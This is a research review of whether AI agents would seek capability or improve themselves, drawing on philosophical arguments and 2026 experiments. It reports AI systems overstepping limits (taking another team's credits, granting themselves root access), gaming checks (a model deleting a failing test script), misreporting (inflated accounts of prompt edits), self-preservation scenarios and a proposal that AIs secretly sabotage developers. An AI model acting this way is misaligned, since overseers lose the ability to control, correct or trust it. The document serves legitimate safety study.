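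The even odds weaken Goal Pursuit less than they seem to. In another of Gallow's examples, an agent is offered five prizes, one a day. Each day it can take the prize or wait for the next one, and taking a prize ends the game. Taking the first prize is as likely to be better than waiting for any particular later one as it is to be worse. But four of the five plans begin with waiting, so an agent with random desires has an 80% chance of waiting on the first day. Gallow accepts this and finds a general bias toward choices that allow more choices later, as becoming more capable often does. When it does, the two biases work in opposite directions, and his proofs don't establish which is stronger.

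Gallow also assumes that desires are random, in the sense that how much an agent values one possible world is unrelated to how much it values another. A delivery agent with such desires might love delivering 85 parcels and hate delivering 95. The goals that people give AI systems are rarely like that. If an agent values similar outcomes similarly and prefers more of something to less, greater ability is usually an advantage.

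Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, proposes that an action promotes a goal only in comparison with a particular alternative. The natural answer, that an action promotes a goal if it makes success more likely, doesn't specify what to compare the action with. Sharadin imagines a job applicant who will get the job by writing to either the department chair or the dean, but not by writing to the college president. If the applicant would otherwise write to the dean, then writing to the chair doesn't raise the probability of success, even though it guarantees the job.

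He applies this to physical resources, but it also applies to capability. Acquiring extreme resources rather than none promotes almost any goal, but few agents will face only those two options. Acquiring extreme rather than moderate resources would be more worrying, but many goals don't benefit from the extra resources. Someone who wants a stick of gum is as likely to get it with $1 as with $1 million. Even for an open-ended goal, such as calculating digits of pi, pursuing extreme resources is harder than pursuing moderate ones and can fail in worse ways.

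Sharadin is right that the alternative matters. But an agent can make a small improvement and then compare the next one with stopping. An agent with an endless goal and a long future could become far more capable this way without ever comparing extreme capability with moderate capability.

Sharadin also considers an account on which an action promotes a goal by making the world more like what the goal describes. On this view, counting one more grain of sand promotes the goal of counting every grain, but building a better camera doesn't. This may be a sensible use of the word "promote", but it doesn't help predict behavior. An agent that maximizes expected utility will build the camera if it expects to count more sand that way.

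### Systems that don't maximize a single goal

Most of these arguments, on both sides, assume an agent that systematically maximizes something, which current AI systems may not do. Even a system that does may consider only a narrow set of actions, as an ordinary chess program does. Responsible Intelligent Systems concedes that this changes if programmers widen the search. Developers have since widened it a great deal by building AI agents that can write and run code, and so can also change their own tools.

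Heylighen (2026) raises a more basic objection in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, starting from the point that no real agent can evaluate everything it might do. Even chess, with about 30 possible moves at each of about 60 turns, has more possible sequences of moves than the universe has particles. In Heylighen's view, real intelligence considers only what seems relevant, and it judges relevance by many values that keep one another in check. Language models absorb such values from human text and choose each step of a plan because it is plausible in context. They would therefore adopt an instrumental goal only if it seemed a plausible and acceptable step.

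Heylighen is right that perfect maximizers are impossible, but an agent can pursue a goal effectively without being one. Chess programs beat the best human players without examining every sequence. An agent that compares just two plans, starting now or first writing a script to speed up the work, can still pick the better one. Human text is full of advice to prepare before starting, which also makes writing the script a very plausible step. And an agent far from optimal has more room to improve. Heylighen's objection is therefore a better argument against the single-minded pursuit of capability than against ordinary self-improvement.

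Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about strength of motivation. A state that seeks power won't necessarily destroy all its competitors, because it may also care at least modestly about the people in other states. AI systems might likewise want power, but not enough to seek human extinction. A modest concern for people may not be enough, though, if the agent could gain a lot by overriding it, which is Thorstad's worry about rapid swamping.

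### What survives for capability

Goal Realization holds up well for capability, because an agent can usually leave an ability unused and so is seldom worse off for having it. The main exceptions are abilities that would make others trust the agent less and improvements that change the agent's goals.

Goal Pursuit is true of only some agents. It is plausible for an agent that can consider changing itself, has enough work ahead to make the effort worthwhile, and doesn't strongly value staying as it is. Developers largely determine whether a system meets these conditions. Counting possible goals adds little, because nobody picks an AI system's goals at random.

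None of the arguments establishes Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, and it is harder to establish for capability than for resources. Tarsney notes that even power, in his sense, doesn't have to reduce anyone else's. If a group of friends are so deferential that any one of them could decide the pizza toppings, each has complete power over the order. Gaining capability often takes even less from others. An agent that seizes a power station leaves less electricity for everyone else, but an agent can find a better search algorithm without taking anything from anyone. To disempower people, it would also have to take the computing power and energy they depend on, or use its new abilities against them.

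Most of these arguments assume that the improved system will still want what the present one wants, and this may be their weakest premise. For an agent that doubts it, greater capability could be a reason not to change itself, because a more capable system with different goals would be better at working against the agent's current goals.

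## Whether an agent would fear its improved self

People worry about very capable AI partly because nobody knows how to make sure that such a system will pursue the goals its makers intend. Researchers call this the alignment problem. Salib argues that an agent considering self-improvement faces the same problem, because it doesn't know how to make sure that its improved self will pursue its current goals. He therefore expects most AIs that could improve themselves to have very good reasons not to. "Fear" here means only having such reasons.

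Salib wrote the first version of the paper in May 2023, and the online publication Lawfare published it a year later. The comparison between human and AI builders is older. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes a builder, human or AI, that decides exactly what its successor will be like but is much less intelligent than it. This can go wrong even if the successor isn't malicious, because the builder may not fully understand its own goals.

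### Copied goals, shared goals and retraining

In Salib's simplest case, an AI that makes paperclips builds a more capable AI and tells it to collect steel. The steel collector soon starts taking apart the hardware the first AI runs on.

The obvious remedy is to give the successor the first AI's own goal, but copying the first AI's objective function could still leave the two in conflict. The objective function is the formula that scored the first AI's behavior during training. If it gives a system credit only for the paperclips it makes itself, the successor gets credit only for its own. The two then compete for the same steel, and the successor is the stronger competitor.

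To avoid this, the first AI could score both systems together, so that whatever raises one's score raises the other's. Or it could retrain its own weights, which would leave only one system. Either method would work if systems always came to want what their objective function rewards. But a system can also come to want something that merely coincided with the reward in training, like the game-playing agent that learned to collect keys. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization.

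Salib imagines a first AI that was rewarded in training for making paperclips, made them by bending metal, and came to value the bending for its own sake. This AI then trains a successor on the same objective function. The successor finds that casting paperclips is more efficient, earns large rewards for it, and comes to value casting. The successor is better by the objective function because it makes more paperclips, but it is a disaster for what the first AI wants, because it will cast metal that the first AI could have bent. The first AI has reason to stop it, and the successor, expecting this, has reason to attack first.

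The first AI would have to pass on its preference for bending, but nobody can yet identify such a preference in a model's weights. Until the AI can read its own goals, it is no better able to do this than its human makers were. In the interview *Peter Salib on AI Self-Improvement* (Rozenshtein, Salib and Patja, 2024), Salib applies the same reasoning to an AI that adds parameters to its own network and continues training. Such an AI might start as a paperclip maximizer and end up tampering with its own score.

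Salib thinks misgeneralization is the default for highly capable systems. Many goals correlate with the intended one during training, so a system's first rewards will probably come from pursuing one of the others. Concrete goals are also easier to plan around. People plan their mornings around food, not around how many descendants they will have. Developers also discard systems that openly pursue their score. These reasons are most convincing for a successor trained from scratch. A short round of further training starts with a system that already values bending, and if casting never comes up, nothing in the training favors it.

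### Exact copies and faster hardware

An AI that copies itself exactly does no new training, so its goals have no opportunity to shift. Salib still sees two risks. First, large groups, such as governments and corporations, often act in ways their members don't want. Second, if the AI's goal refers to the AI itself, as in "maximize the metal that AI1 bends", each copy may want to do the bending itself. Salib expects such goals to be common because training usually has to reward a system for what it does, not for what happens anywhere in the world.

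This second risk seems smaller for today's AI agents, whose immediate goals come largely from written instructions. An agent told to fix a bug has no obvious reason to object if a copy fixes it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes agents that already delegate hours of work to other agents.

Salib accepts that faster hardware is a limited and fairly safe improvement. He adds that the AI might have to do something conspicuous to get it, such as building a semiconductor factory, and that a large increase in speed might change its priorities. A simulated human brain that ran very fast would find the physical world frustratingly slow and would probably spend its time differently from the original person. But an AI can also rent processors, which is much less conspicuous. And an agent can spend its time differently without changing its final goal, as Omohundro's badly specified chess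 robot shows.

### Gans's economic model

The economist Gans (2017) had already reached a similar conclusion with a formal model in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*. Agents in the model don't have to trade, because any agent can take what a weaker one owns. An AI that makes paperclips starts with no power but can spend resources to gain it, and Gans works out conditions under which it would continue until it owned everything.

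Gans then adds two assumptions. An AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with specialized goals, and gaining power requires a specialist in it. Such a specialist would soon be stronger than the paperclip AI, and would use everything it could seize, including the paperclip AI's resources, to become stronger. The paperclip AI would then make no paperclips, so it does better to leave the specialist off. It would still switch on research specialists, because they can't take its resources, and they would have the same reason not to switch on a power specialist.

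Gans argues that it would not help the paperclip AI to give the specialist the goal of handing over whatever it seizes. The specialist could never be sure that it had enough power or that its work was over, so it would keep gathering power with resources that the paperclip AI wanted for paperclips. He leaves open whether an AI could instead improve itself directly and stay committed to its original goal, in which case the danger would return.

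Salib considers Gans's assumptions too strong and tries to do without them. Gans's conclusion is also narrower than Salib's, because it gives an AI a reason not to create something more powerful than itself, but no reason to avoid getting better at making paperclips. In practice, gaining power and getting better at a task are hard to separate. For example, a research AI that discovers flaws in banking software has also discovered a way to take money.

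### How likely the goal must be to survive

The forum post *If Alignment is Hard, then so is Self-Improvement* argues that an agent shouldn't improve itself unless it can guarantee that the more powerful version will share its goals. But an agent that maximizes expected utility would accept some risk of its goals changing if improving itself were better, on average, than staying as it is.

Suppose the agent will produce 1 unit of whatever it values if it stays as it is. An improvement would multiply its output by (1 + g) and keep its goal with probability q. If the goal changes, the agent expects to get nothing that it now values. The improvement then pays only if

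q(1 + g) > 1.

For a 20% gain, q must be above 1/1.2, or about 0.83. For an elevenfold gain, q need only be above 1/11, or about 0.09, so the agent should go ahead even with a 90% chance of losing its goal.

This favors Salib's conclusion for small improvements and counts against it for large ones. But a changed successor may be worse than worthless, because it may work against the old goal. Suppose it destroys c units for every unit that a faithful successor would have produced. The condition becomes

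(1 + g)(q − c(1 − q)) > 1.

The table shows how high q must then be.

| Output multiplied by | Changed successor produces nothing of value (c = 0) | It does as much harm as a faithful one does good (c = 1) | It does twice as much harm (c = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| 11 | 0.09 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.67 |

If a changed successor would do as much harm as a faithful one would do good, self-improvement is worthwhile only if the goal is more likely than not to survive. This holds however large the gain in capability, because greater capability increases the possible harm as fast as the possible benefit. In general, the probability q that the goal survives must be above c/(1 + c), where c is the ratio of the possible harm to the possible benefit.

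How much harm is possible depends on the agent's goal. The metal bender can lose all its future bending and what it has already bent, but little else. An agent that cares about human welfare has far more to lose, and so more reason for caution, because a changed successor could hurt people who would otherwise have been fine.

A changed goal may also overlap with the old one. If the agent values a changed successor's work half as much as a faithful successor's, then q, the probability that the goal stays the same, needs to be only about 0.67 for a 20% gain in output to be worthwhile. Under the same assumption, any improvement that more than doubles output is worthwhile even if the goal is certain to change.

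The agent's choice also depends on its prospects if it stays as it is. Salib notes that people will probably stop running an AI once they have a better one. He sees this as a reason for AIs to obstruct human progress, but it also gives an AI a reason to gamble on improving itself. If it expects to produce only a quarter of a unit before its owners retire it, and a changed successor would be worthless but not harmful, a 20% gain is worth the risk whenever q is above about 0.21.

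An agent that repeats a favorable gamble can still end up unlikely to keep its goal. If each round of self-modification increases output by 20% and has a 90% chance of preserving the goal, expected output toward that goal rises by 8% per round. After 20 rounds, it is about 4.7 times what it was, but the goal has only about a 12% chance of having survived. The average is high because output is 38 times as large in the cases where the goal survives. An agent with a limited goal would have no use for so much output and could stop early. An agent that chooses imperfectly might lose its goal without deciding to take the risk. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) concludes that imperfect optimization can make alignment deteriorate exponentially through self-modification, although in theory a perfect maximizer that foresees the effects of its changes preserves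 its goals.

### Six orders for three capabilities

In Salib's account, an AI might still improve itself if it didn't see the risk or knew how to avoid it. The outcome depends on the order in which AI gains three capabilities: improving itself, seeing the risk in doing so, and aligning a successor with its own goals.

| Order in which the capabilities appear | What Salib expects | Danger at first sight |
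|---|---|---|
| 1. Improving, seeing the risk, aligning | Some improvement, then a pause until it can align a successor | Moderate |
| 2. Improving, aligning, seeing the risk | Improvement to the limit without a pause | High |
| 3. Seeing the risk, improving, aligning | No improvement until it has the other two | Low |
| 4. Seeing the risk, aligning, improving | No improvement until it has the other two | Low |
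| 5. Aligning, seeing the risk, improving | Improvement to the limit as soon as it is able | High |
| 6. Aligning, improving, seeing the risk | Improvement to the limit as soon as it is able | High |

Salib thinks the third order is by far the most likely, because AI will usually solve easier problems first. To see the risk, an AI only has to understand that it has goals and that a more capable system might have different ones. To improve itself deliberately, it must also know that it is an AI and be able to do advanced machine learning research. Aligning a successor is harder still, because only a few of the ways to build a more capable AI would produce an aligned one. The evidence in 2024 fit this ranking. Most people could follow the argument for AI risk, few could advance the state of the art in AI, and nobody had solved alignment. GPT-4 could also explain the risk, but it wasn't very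 good at machine learning research.

Salib therefore predicts that progress will level off for a time once AI reaches roughly human ability, "at least if AIs have their way." That would give people a fair chance of solving alignment first.

He also finds some comfort in the other orders. The fourth, fifth and sixth are likely only if aligning AI is easier than improving it. People can already improve AI, so in that case they should soon be able to align it too. This assumes that alignment is about equally hard for everyone. But an AI with a short, explicit goal might find a way to build successors that share that goal, and that method might not help people who want an AI to respect everything they care about. If an AI solves the problem first, it will preserve whatever goals it has, even if they are wrong.

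Another weakness of the ranking is that an AI may be able to see a risk and still not act on it. GPT-4's explanations showed that it understood the argument, but not that it would consider the argument when someone asked it to speed up a training program.

### Refusing together

Even if every AI would prefer that none of them improved themselves, competition might lead them all to do so. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) works out when this happens for two parties, such as companies or countries, and the reasoning also applies to two AIs. A party that starts recursive self-improvement gains 1 and causes expected damage of r to both parties.

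Suppose first that the damage adds up if both parties start. With r = 3/4, each party gains 1/4 by starting, whatever the other does. But if both start, each ends up with 1 − 3/2 = −1/2, whereas each would get 0 if neither started, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. With r = 3/2, even a party that cares only about itself does better by not starting.

Now suppose one catastrophe is as bad as two, so the damage doesn't add up. With r = 3/2, each party should hold back if the other does. But if the other starts, a party gets −1/2 by joining in and −3/2 by holding back. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. It is usually easier to solve than a prisoner's dilemma, because each party only needs to be confident that the other will hold back. Salib suspects that AI development may be a stag hunt.

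Salib expects AIs to be better than people at providing this confidence. They might show one another their code, or an AI might predict what an exact copy of itself will do. At first, only one or a few AIs may be able to improve themselves. The idea of sharing code fits badly with the rest of his argument. If an AI can't read its own goals in its weights, it probably can't read a rival's either. Salib acknowledges that this may be a hard problem. Copies avoid it, but AIs from competing companies aren't copies of one another.

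Manheim also suggests, in *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research*, that AIs may coordinate differently from people. One commenter on the essay replies that an AI might reason, as people do, that if it refuses, "some other company's AI will forge ahead anyway." Such AIs would also be under pressure to believe that their alignment methods work, because that belief would let them continue their research. Another commenter expects AIs to become more certain about the danger as they learn to think more clearly, which would help only if the danger is real.

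Salib goes further and imagines AIs preventing people from improving AI by corrupting data, adding bugs to code or damaging hardware. He suggests this might save humanity from building something worse. But an AI that secretly sabotages its developers is already outside their control, and they could not tell whether it was protecting them or only itself.

### Improvements that leave the goal alone

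Many commenters on internet forums have replied to Salib that an AI could become much more capable using only improvements that don't change its goals, such as better processors or narrow systems trained for particular jobs. Salib agrees that some improvements are less risky, but thinks they are also less likely to transform what an AI can do.

The calculation above shows why an agent might start with safer changes. A 10% gain that keeps the goal with probability 0.99 multiplies expected output by about 1.09, compared with 1.04 for a 30% gain that keeps it with probability 0.8. The safer change may also make the agent good enough at research to carry out the riskier one safely later.

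One commenter, Griffin Young, draws a more limited conclusion that seems right. Salib's argument identifies a real obstacle to runaway improvement, because an AI would first have to become uncontrollable using only methods it considers safe. But what it considers safe can expand with each round of improvement, so the obstacle may delay a cautious AI more than stop it.

Salib argues that an agent couldn't protect its goals by making small changes, testing each one and restoring a backup if its goals shifted, because the changed AI would want to keep its new goals. This is a good argument if the agent changes its only copy, but it is weaker if the original keeps running and tests a modified copy that it can delete. Even then, a capable copy might hide its changed goals until the test was over.

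### Simple goals and indifferent agents

Salib's reasons for an AI to avoid improving itself may hold back the wrong systems. An agent whose goal fits in a few lines of code can copy it exactly, and might even be able to prove that a new program still pursues it, but an agent with something like human values can do neither. So the AI that people would most like to see improve might have the most reason to hesitate, while a paperclip maximizer might go ahead.

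The difference is probably smaller for trained systems. The metal bender's goal is easy to state, but it is still somewhere in the weights, and training can replace it with casting.

KvmanThinking (2025), in *Shouldn't taking over the world be easier than recursively self-improving*, asks how an AI could improve itself without first becoming clever enough to preserve its goals. The commenter faul_sname answers that the first AIs to improve themselves may be those that don't care about preserving their goals. If 99 out of 100 agents refuse to build a more capable successor, the hundredth will build one. That agent may not care what its successor wants, or may be wrong about it.

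If each agent independently has a 1% chance of going ahead, the chance that at least one does is about 63% with 100 agents and more than 99.99% with 1,000. Salib's hope that there will be only a few such AIs is therefore important to his case. That hope is harder to maintain when developers can run many copies of a model, although exact copies may all make the same choice.

KvmanThinking objects that any agent with a goal cares whether its successor pursues that goal. In reply, faul_sname describes an ordinary AI agent asked to speed up a piece of code. It will rearrange operations and test the results, but it is very unlikely to ask whether someone will use the code to train a rival AI. Another commenter, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, asks why anyone should be confident that such systems act as if they had a utility function that strongly favors preserving their values. Salib's conclusion requires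 an agent that looks well beyond its task, and an agent can be very good at machine learning without doing so.

### When developers assign the work

Salib's prediction is about improvement that an AI chooses, but he says in the interview that leading companies are deliberately making models better at AI research. He concludes only that immediate self-improvement "should not be the default."

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. It could also match or outperform skilled people at running well-specified experiments, but was still much worse at choosing goals. Salib predicted a plateau only if AIs get their way, so this doesn't refute him. But a plateau would now require models to refuse or obstruct the work their developers give them.

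Anthropic writes that if AIs come to design their own successors, they might be wise enough to halt development when they can't solve the alignment problem, or the rare misalignment in today's models might grow from one successor to the next until people lose control. An AI that openly refused to build a successor because it couldn't vouch for it would give developers a useful warning, which they wouldn't get from an AI that didn't consider the question or assumed that its methods worked.

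As an ordinary user, Conitzer asked an AI to train the largest language model it could from scratch, and it did so without further help. When he asked it to improve the model, it tried many changes, apparently with some success. But the new model was far less capable than the AI that built it, so the AI had nothing to fear from it. A harder test would be to ask an AI to build a successor that could replace it.

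## What language models do when they can change themselves

Conitzer's AI improved a language model because he asked it to, so its work is not evidence of the drive Omohundro described. To show that drive, a model would have to seek capability without being asked, as a means to some other goal, and give something up to get it. The sacrifice matters because a model that gives nothing up might make a change for hardly any reason.

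Suppose a coding agent has two hours to fix bugs and spends the first 20 minutes writing a debugging tool nobody requested. One could test whether the agent wrote the tool as a means of fixing bugs by varying how many there are. With a hundred bugs, the tool would probably save more time than it took to write, but with one it wouldn't. If the agent writes the tool only when there are many bugs, it probably does so because the tool is useful. If it writes the tool either way, it may just be imitating programmers in its training data.

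It also matters whether a model acts or only writes about acting, because a model can describe itself as eager to grow without giving up anything to do so.

### Six models rewrite their own instructions

In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let six language models rewrite their own system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. Every run started with an empty prompt. The model drafted a prompt, held test conversations with a copy of itself that used the draft, and wrote down what it found. It could then adopt the draft, discard it, or end the run by declaring that no further change would help. If it adopted the draft, it left a note for the next version, and the process began again. Stroganov normally stopped a run after 20 versions.

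In some runs the models had no assigned goal. In others, Stroganov told them to make themselves happier, or better in whatever sense they chose. Stroganov always told them that stopping was acceptable. Each model did three runs under each instruction, for a total of 54 runs across all models. The table shows how often the models chose to stop.

| Model | No assigned goal | Become happier | Become better | All runs |
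|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 100% |
| Grok-4 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 67% |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 44% |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 11% |
| All models | 83% | 50% | 39% | 57% |

Opus stopped within three versions in eight of its nine runs. GPT-4o nearly always continued to the limit, and one run that Stroganov extended to version 101 still hadn't stopped. Grok-4's zero is hard to interpret because those three runs hit a technical limit at version 18 or 19.

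The models that stopped early also tested their drafts more thoroughly. Opus held about 14 test conversations per version and discarded 72% of its drafts, while GPT-4o held about three and discarded 4%. The connection is weak, though, since Gemini discarded 44% of its drafts and still stopped in only two of nine runs.

These stopping rates mostly measure how a model handles an open-ended assignment. Stroganov gave the models the tools and the task, and they had no other work to neglect, so they lost nothing they had reason to value by editing again. Comparing the instructions is more informative. Grok-4 and GPT-5.1 always stopped when they had no goal, but almost never when Stroganov told them to become better. If they had a strong tendency to improve themselves on their own, the instruction should have made less difference. However, each condition had only three runs, so a single different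 run would change a result by 33 percentage points.

### Runs with no assigned goal

In all 18 runs without an assigned goal, the models produced at least one new prompt, although they could have stopped at once. This may not be unrequested self-improvement, because Stroganov had placed the models in a process built for editing prompts, and the instructions suggested exploring different versions of themselves as one way to use it.

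The runs are also a poor test of Omohundro's argument, because a model with no goal has nothing that greater capability would help it achieve. If it edits its prompt anyway, the behavior is closer to curiosity, or to a habit of using available tools, than to pursuing an instrumental goal.

The prompts the models wrote were mild. Stroganov searched the 134 prompts from these runs for words about domination, manipulation, deception and power-seeking, and found none. The word "harm" appeared in three runs, always in passages about avoiding it. On average, 91% of a run's prompts mentioned helpfulness, 67% curiosity and 63% honesty. These figures are upper bounds because the search also counted unrelated words containing the same letters. A keyword search can also miss ambitions expressed in other words.

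### Whether the changes were improvements

Stroganov then checked a sample of the changes that models had made when told to become better. For each change, the model answered one of its own earlier test questions with the old prompt and again with the new one. The same model, using the old prompt, judged which answer was better without being told which prompt had produced which answer. Stroganov presented each pair in both orders and counted a preference only if it was the same both times. Gemini-3 Pro was no longer available for this part.

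| Model | Comparisons | New prompt better | Old prompt better | No reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Grok-4 | 20 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 18 | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

Of the 76 comparisons, 18 favored the new prompt, 16 favored the old one, and 42 showed no reliable difference. Opus did best, but mostly because its first prompt beat having no prompt. In the six comparisons that involved later changes by the two Claude models, the new prompt was better in two, worse in two and made no difference in two. Across all five models, a first prompt beat an empty one in only nine of 16 comparisons.

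The models' own accounts were much more positive. Between versions 49 and 50, GPT-4o kept the same eight sections, replaced words such as "Enhanced" with "Unbounded", and described the result as a "remarkable evolution." Grok-4 added "health literacy" to a list and called the new prompt "a genuine step forward." GPT-5.1's prompts grew from about 800 words to 2,400, and the judge often preferred the shorter, more concrete answers from the older prompts.

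Stroganov also searched 631 of the models' notes and explanations and found none that mentioned that an apparent gain might be luck. No model repeated a test to find out. The models in Epoch AI's experiment had a similar weakness.

An agent that wanted capability as a means to other goals would have no reason to keep making changes that gain nothing, so GPT-4o's 101 versions are poor evidence of a drive toward self-improvement. Claude's early stopping is not much evidence against such a drive either, because the chess robot would also stop once its tests showed no further gain.

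An obvious weakness of the audit is that each model judged its own answers. The audit shows whether a model could tell its versions apart, but an outside benchmark might have found differences that the model missed. The experiment also covered only system prompts and not weights, so it can't show how a model would treat a deeper change. The six models date from 2024 and 2025, and by late 2026 developers had replaced them with considerably more capable ones. Stroganov had writing help from Claude, one of the models the paper favors, but published the data so that others can check the results.

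### The values that models write down

Clarity, curiosity and honesty recurred as values in every model's prompts. Each model adopted each of them in at least five of its nine runs, and they were present from the first version. Helpfulness missed this threshold because GPT-4o adopted it in only four runs. No model wrote down a value that favored deception, power-seeking or harm.

The wording was less stable. In 22 of the 54 runs, a model at some point dropped all its vocabulary for honesty, helpfulness, safety or uncertainty. In one run where Stroganov told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to become happier, the prompt shrank from 269 words to eight: "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together." That version mentions neither helpfulness nor uncertainty. Under the same instruction, eight of the 18 final prompts no longer described a user. GPT-4o stopped calling itself an AI and ended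 up with something like a human wellness philosophy.

These models may still have been interested in users, since their weights hadn't changed and training still shapes what a model does on matters its prompt doesn't mention. Stroganov also asked five of the models directly about their values, without any editing, and each model's final prompts were closer to its own answers than to any other model's. In editing their prompts, the models seem mostly to have written down values they already had from training.

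For the same reason, the stable values are weaker evidence than they appear. GPT-4o kept the shared values through 101 versions, but a judge found no difference in its answers from one sampled version to the next, and values can easily stay the same through a long series of changes that don't affect behavior.

*What Happens When AI Aligns Itself?* (Naam, 2026) describes an experiment in which models edited the documents that define their guiding principles. Every model added rules to make itself more honest, to protect people from harm more diligently, and to give the wellbeing of users and society more weight than that of the company that created it. Naam calls the experiment surprisingly positive, but the post also contains warnings about Anthropic and loss of control.

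These shared additions concern conduct rather than capability, so they aren't evidence of a drive to improve. Adding a rule about honesty also doesn't show that a model would be honest when lying would help it. Many users would welcome the rule about companies, but if a developer trained the next model on the edited document, the developer's interests would count for less because a model had decided that they should. Whether that would be an improvement depends on whose values one starts with.

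### Answers to imaginary situations

In 2022, researchers began giving models questionnaires written by other language models, including questions about whether they wanted to improve themselves. The answers are now mainly of historical interest, because they came from much weaker models and because a model can agree that it would like to be more intelligent without having to act on it.

Later tests describe a situation and ask the model what it would do. In *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, Hoscilowicz (2026) used InstrumentalEval, a set of 76 such scenarios that Yufei He and colleagues published in 2025. In these scenarios, a model could avoid shutdown, copy itself, escape monitoring or break into a system. Hoscilowicz ran them on six versions of Qwen3, a model whose weights anyone can download, and added one of two short instructions to each scenario. One encouraged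 the model to keep control of the resources it needed to finish its task. The other told it to be open and accept being overruled, and forbade deception, self-copying and resistance to shutdown. GPT-5.2 then classified the answers.

The larger Qwen3 model trained to follow instructions proposed or endorsed such behavior in 81.69% of its answers with the encouraging instruction and 2.82%, or about two scenarios, with the forbidding one. The rate for the larger model without that training fell less, from 60% to 25%.

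Hoscilowicz compared only these two instructions, and the encouraging one comes close to asking for such proposals, so the results don't show how often the models would make them unasked. But in a model trained to follow instructions, a sentence or two was enough to counteract most of the drive, at least in what the model wrote. An equally short instruction could encourage it.

### Agents with real tools

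Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026), in *SysAdmin*, tested actions instead, by making seven models administrators of a Linux computer in an isolated test environment. In each run, a model worked through 10 maintenance tasks and could see the names of those still to come. One task was to create a user account that could only read log files. If the model also gave itself unrestricted access to the computer, that counted as power-seeking, which Azarm and colleagues define as acquiring resources, evading oversight or resisting termination beyond what the task requires.

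An AI judge flagged 51 of 2,800 tasks, or 1.82%. Human reviewers agreed with 40 of those flags, about 1.4% of all tasks. After correction for the judge's errors, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate, at 5.6%, and the other models ranged from zero to no more than 1.6%. Some of Gemini's total probably came from confusion, since it tended to start on later tasks before anyone had told it what they involved. The average score for acquiring resources, the category closest to seeking capability, was 0.87% before correction.

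Pressure doesn't explain these cases. The judge flagged 2% of tasks when the models were under no special pressure and 1% when Azarm and colleagues threatened to terminate them for poor results. To check that the judge could recognize power-seeking, they told Gemini 2.5 Pro to acquire extra privileges, and the judge flagged all 40 runs. This is reassuring evidence that the judge catches blatant cases, but weak evidence that it catches subtle ones. Azarm and colleagues had also adjusted the judge to ignore unnecessary use of administrator commands where this was standard practice.

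The judge flagged 8.7% of tasks that took a model 16 to 20 turns, compared with 1% of those that took five or fewer. Models may seek more power when they are struggling, but longer tasks also give them more chances to do something the judge will flag, and Gemini's confusion may account for part of the increase.

Low rates can still add up. If every task independently carried a 1.4% chance of such an act, an agent that did 100 tasks would have about a 76% chance of committing at least one such act.

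In principle, the runs were long enough for self-improvement to be worthwhile. Ten tasks of up to 25 turns each allow up to 250 turns, far more than the 60-period threshold in the earlier example. But some struggling models found it easier to tamper with the test. After 15 turns of trying to set up a server, GPT-5.2 deleted the script that tested whether the server worked. An agent that only needs to pass a test has little reason to get better at the task if it can tamper with the test.

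### Shortcuts that agents take because they are useful

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested whether agents gather resources as a means to other goals, which the evidence above does not show. The experiment gave ten models seven workplace tasks, each with an approved procedure and a shortcut. In one, a cloud service was about to exceed its budget, and the agent could either scale it down and request more money or take credits from another team without approval. The shortcut in another task was to submit a job through an account with better access to processors, and in a third it was to hide notes for future sessions.

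Agents took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. Software identified nearly all of these by checking the files and accounts afterward, so the count depends very little on how anyone interprets what a model wrote. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues also varied the rules and incentives. The table shows four of their eight conditions, each with 210 runs.

| Condition | Runs in which agents took the shortcut |
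|---|---|
| Forbidden but useful | 4 (1.9%) |
| Forbidden, and the approved procedure cannot succeed | 37 (17.6%) |
| Permitted and useful | 17 (8.1%) |
| Permitted but useless | 1 (0.5%) |

The last two rows are the best evidence that agents take such steps as a means to an end. The shortcut was permitted in both, but agents almost never took it when it didn't help. Telling them that success was critical made no difference, which suggests that they responded to the shortcut's usefulness rather than the urgency of the request. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues also found 83 cases in which the agent's record supported the view that it took the shortcut for the sake of its task. In 74 of those, the agent had tried the approved procedure first.

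Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 had none. When the approved procedure left the cloud budget 500 credits short, GLM-5.1 took them from another team and wrote that the finance department would sort it out later. GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. Both models could have taken the credits, so the difference lay in which other considerations affected their choices, as Thorstad's bank robbery example would suggest.

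A model may also behave better if it suspects it is being tested. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found clear signs of suspicion in only 11 of the 1,680 transcripts, but a model can suspect a test without mentioning it.

Of all these results, the forbidden shortcuts come closest to meeting the conditions for a drive. Nobody asked for them, they served another goal, and they required breaking a rule, which an agent that cares about the rule would want to avoid. But the agents seldom gained capability from them. Three tasks, about the cloud budget, a software release and a computer due for shutdown, produced 73 of the 86 cases. The other four, including those with the processors and the hidden notes, produced 13 cases in 960 runs, or 1.4%. The processors were for a job the agent was submitting, not for the agent itself. Only the hidden notes would have made the agent better at its later work.

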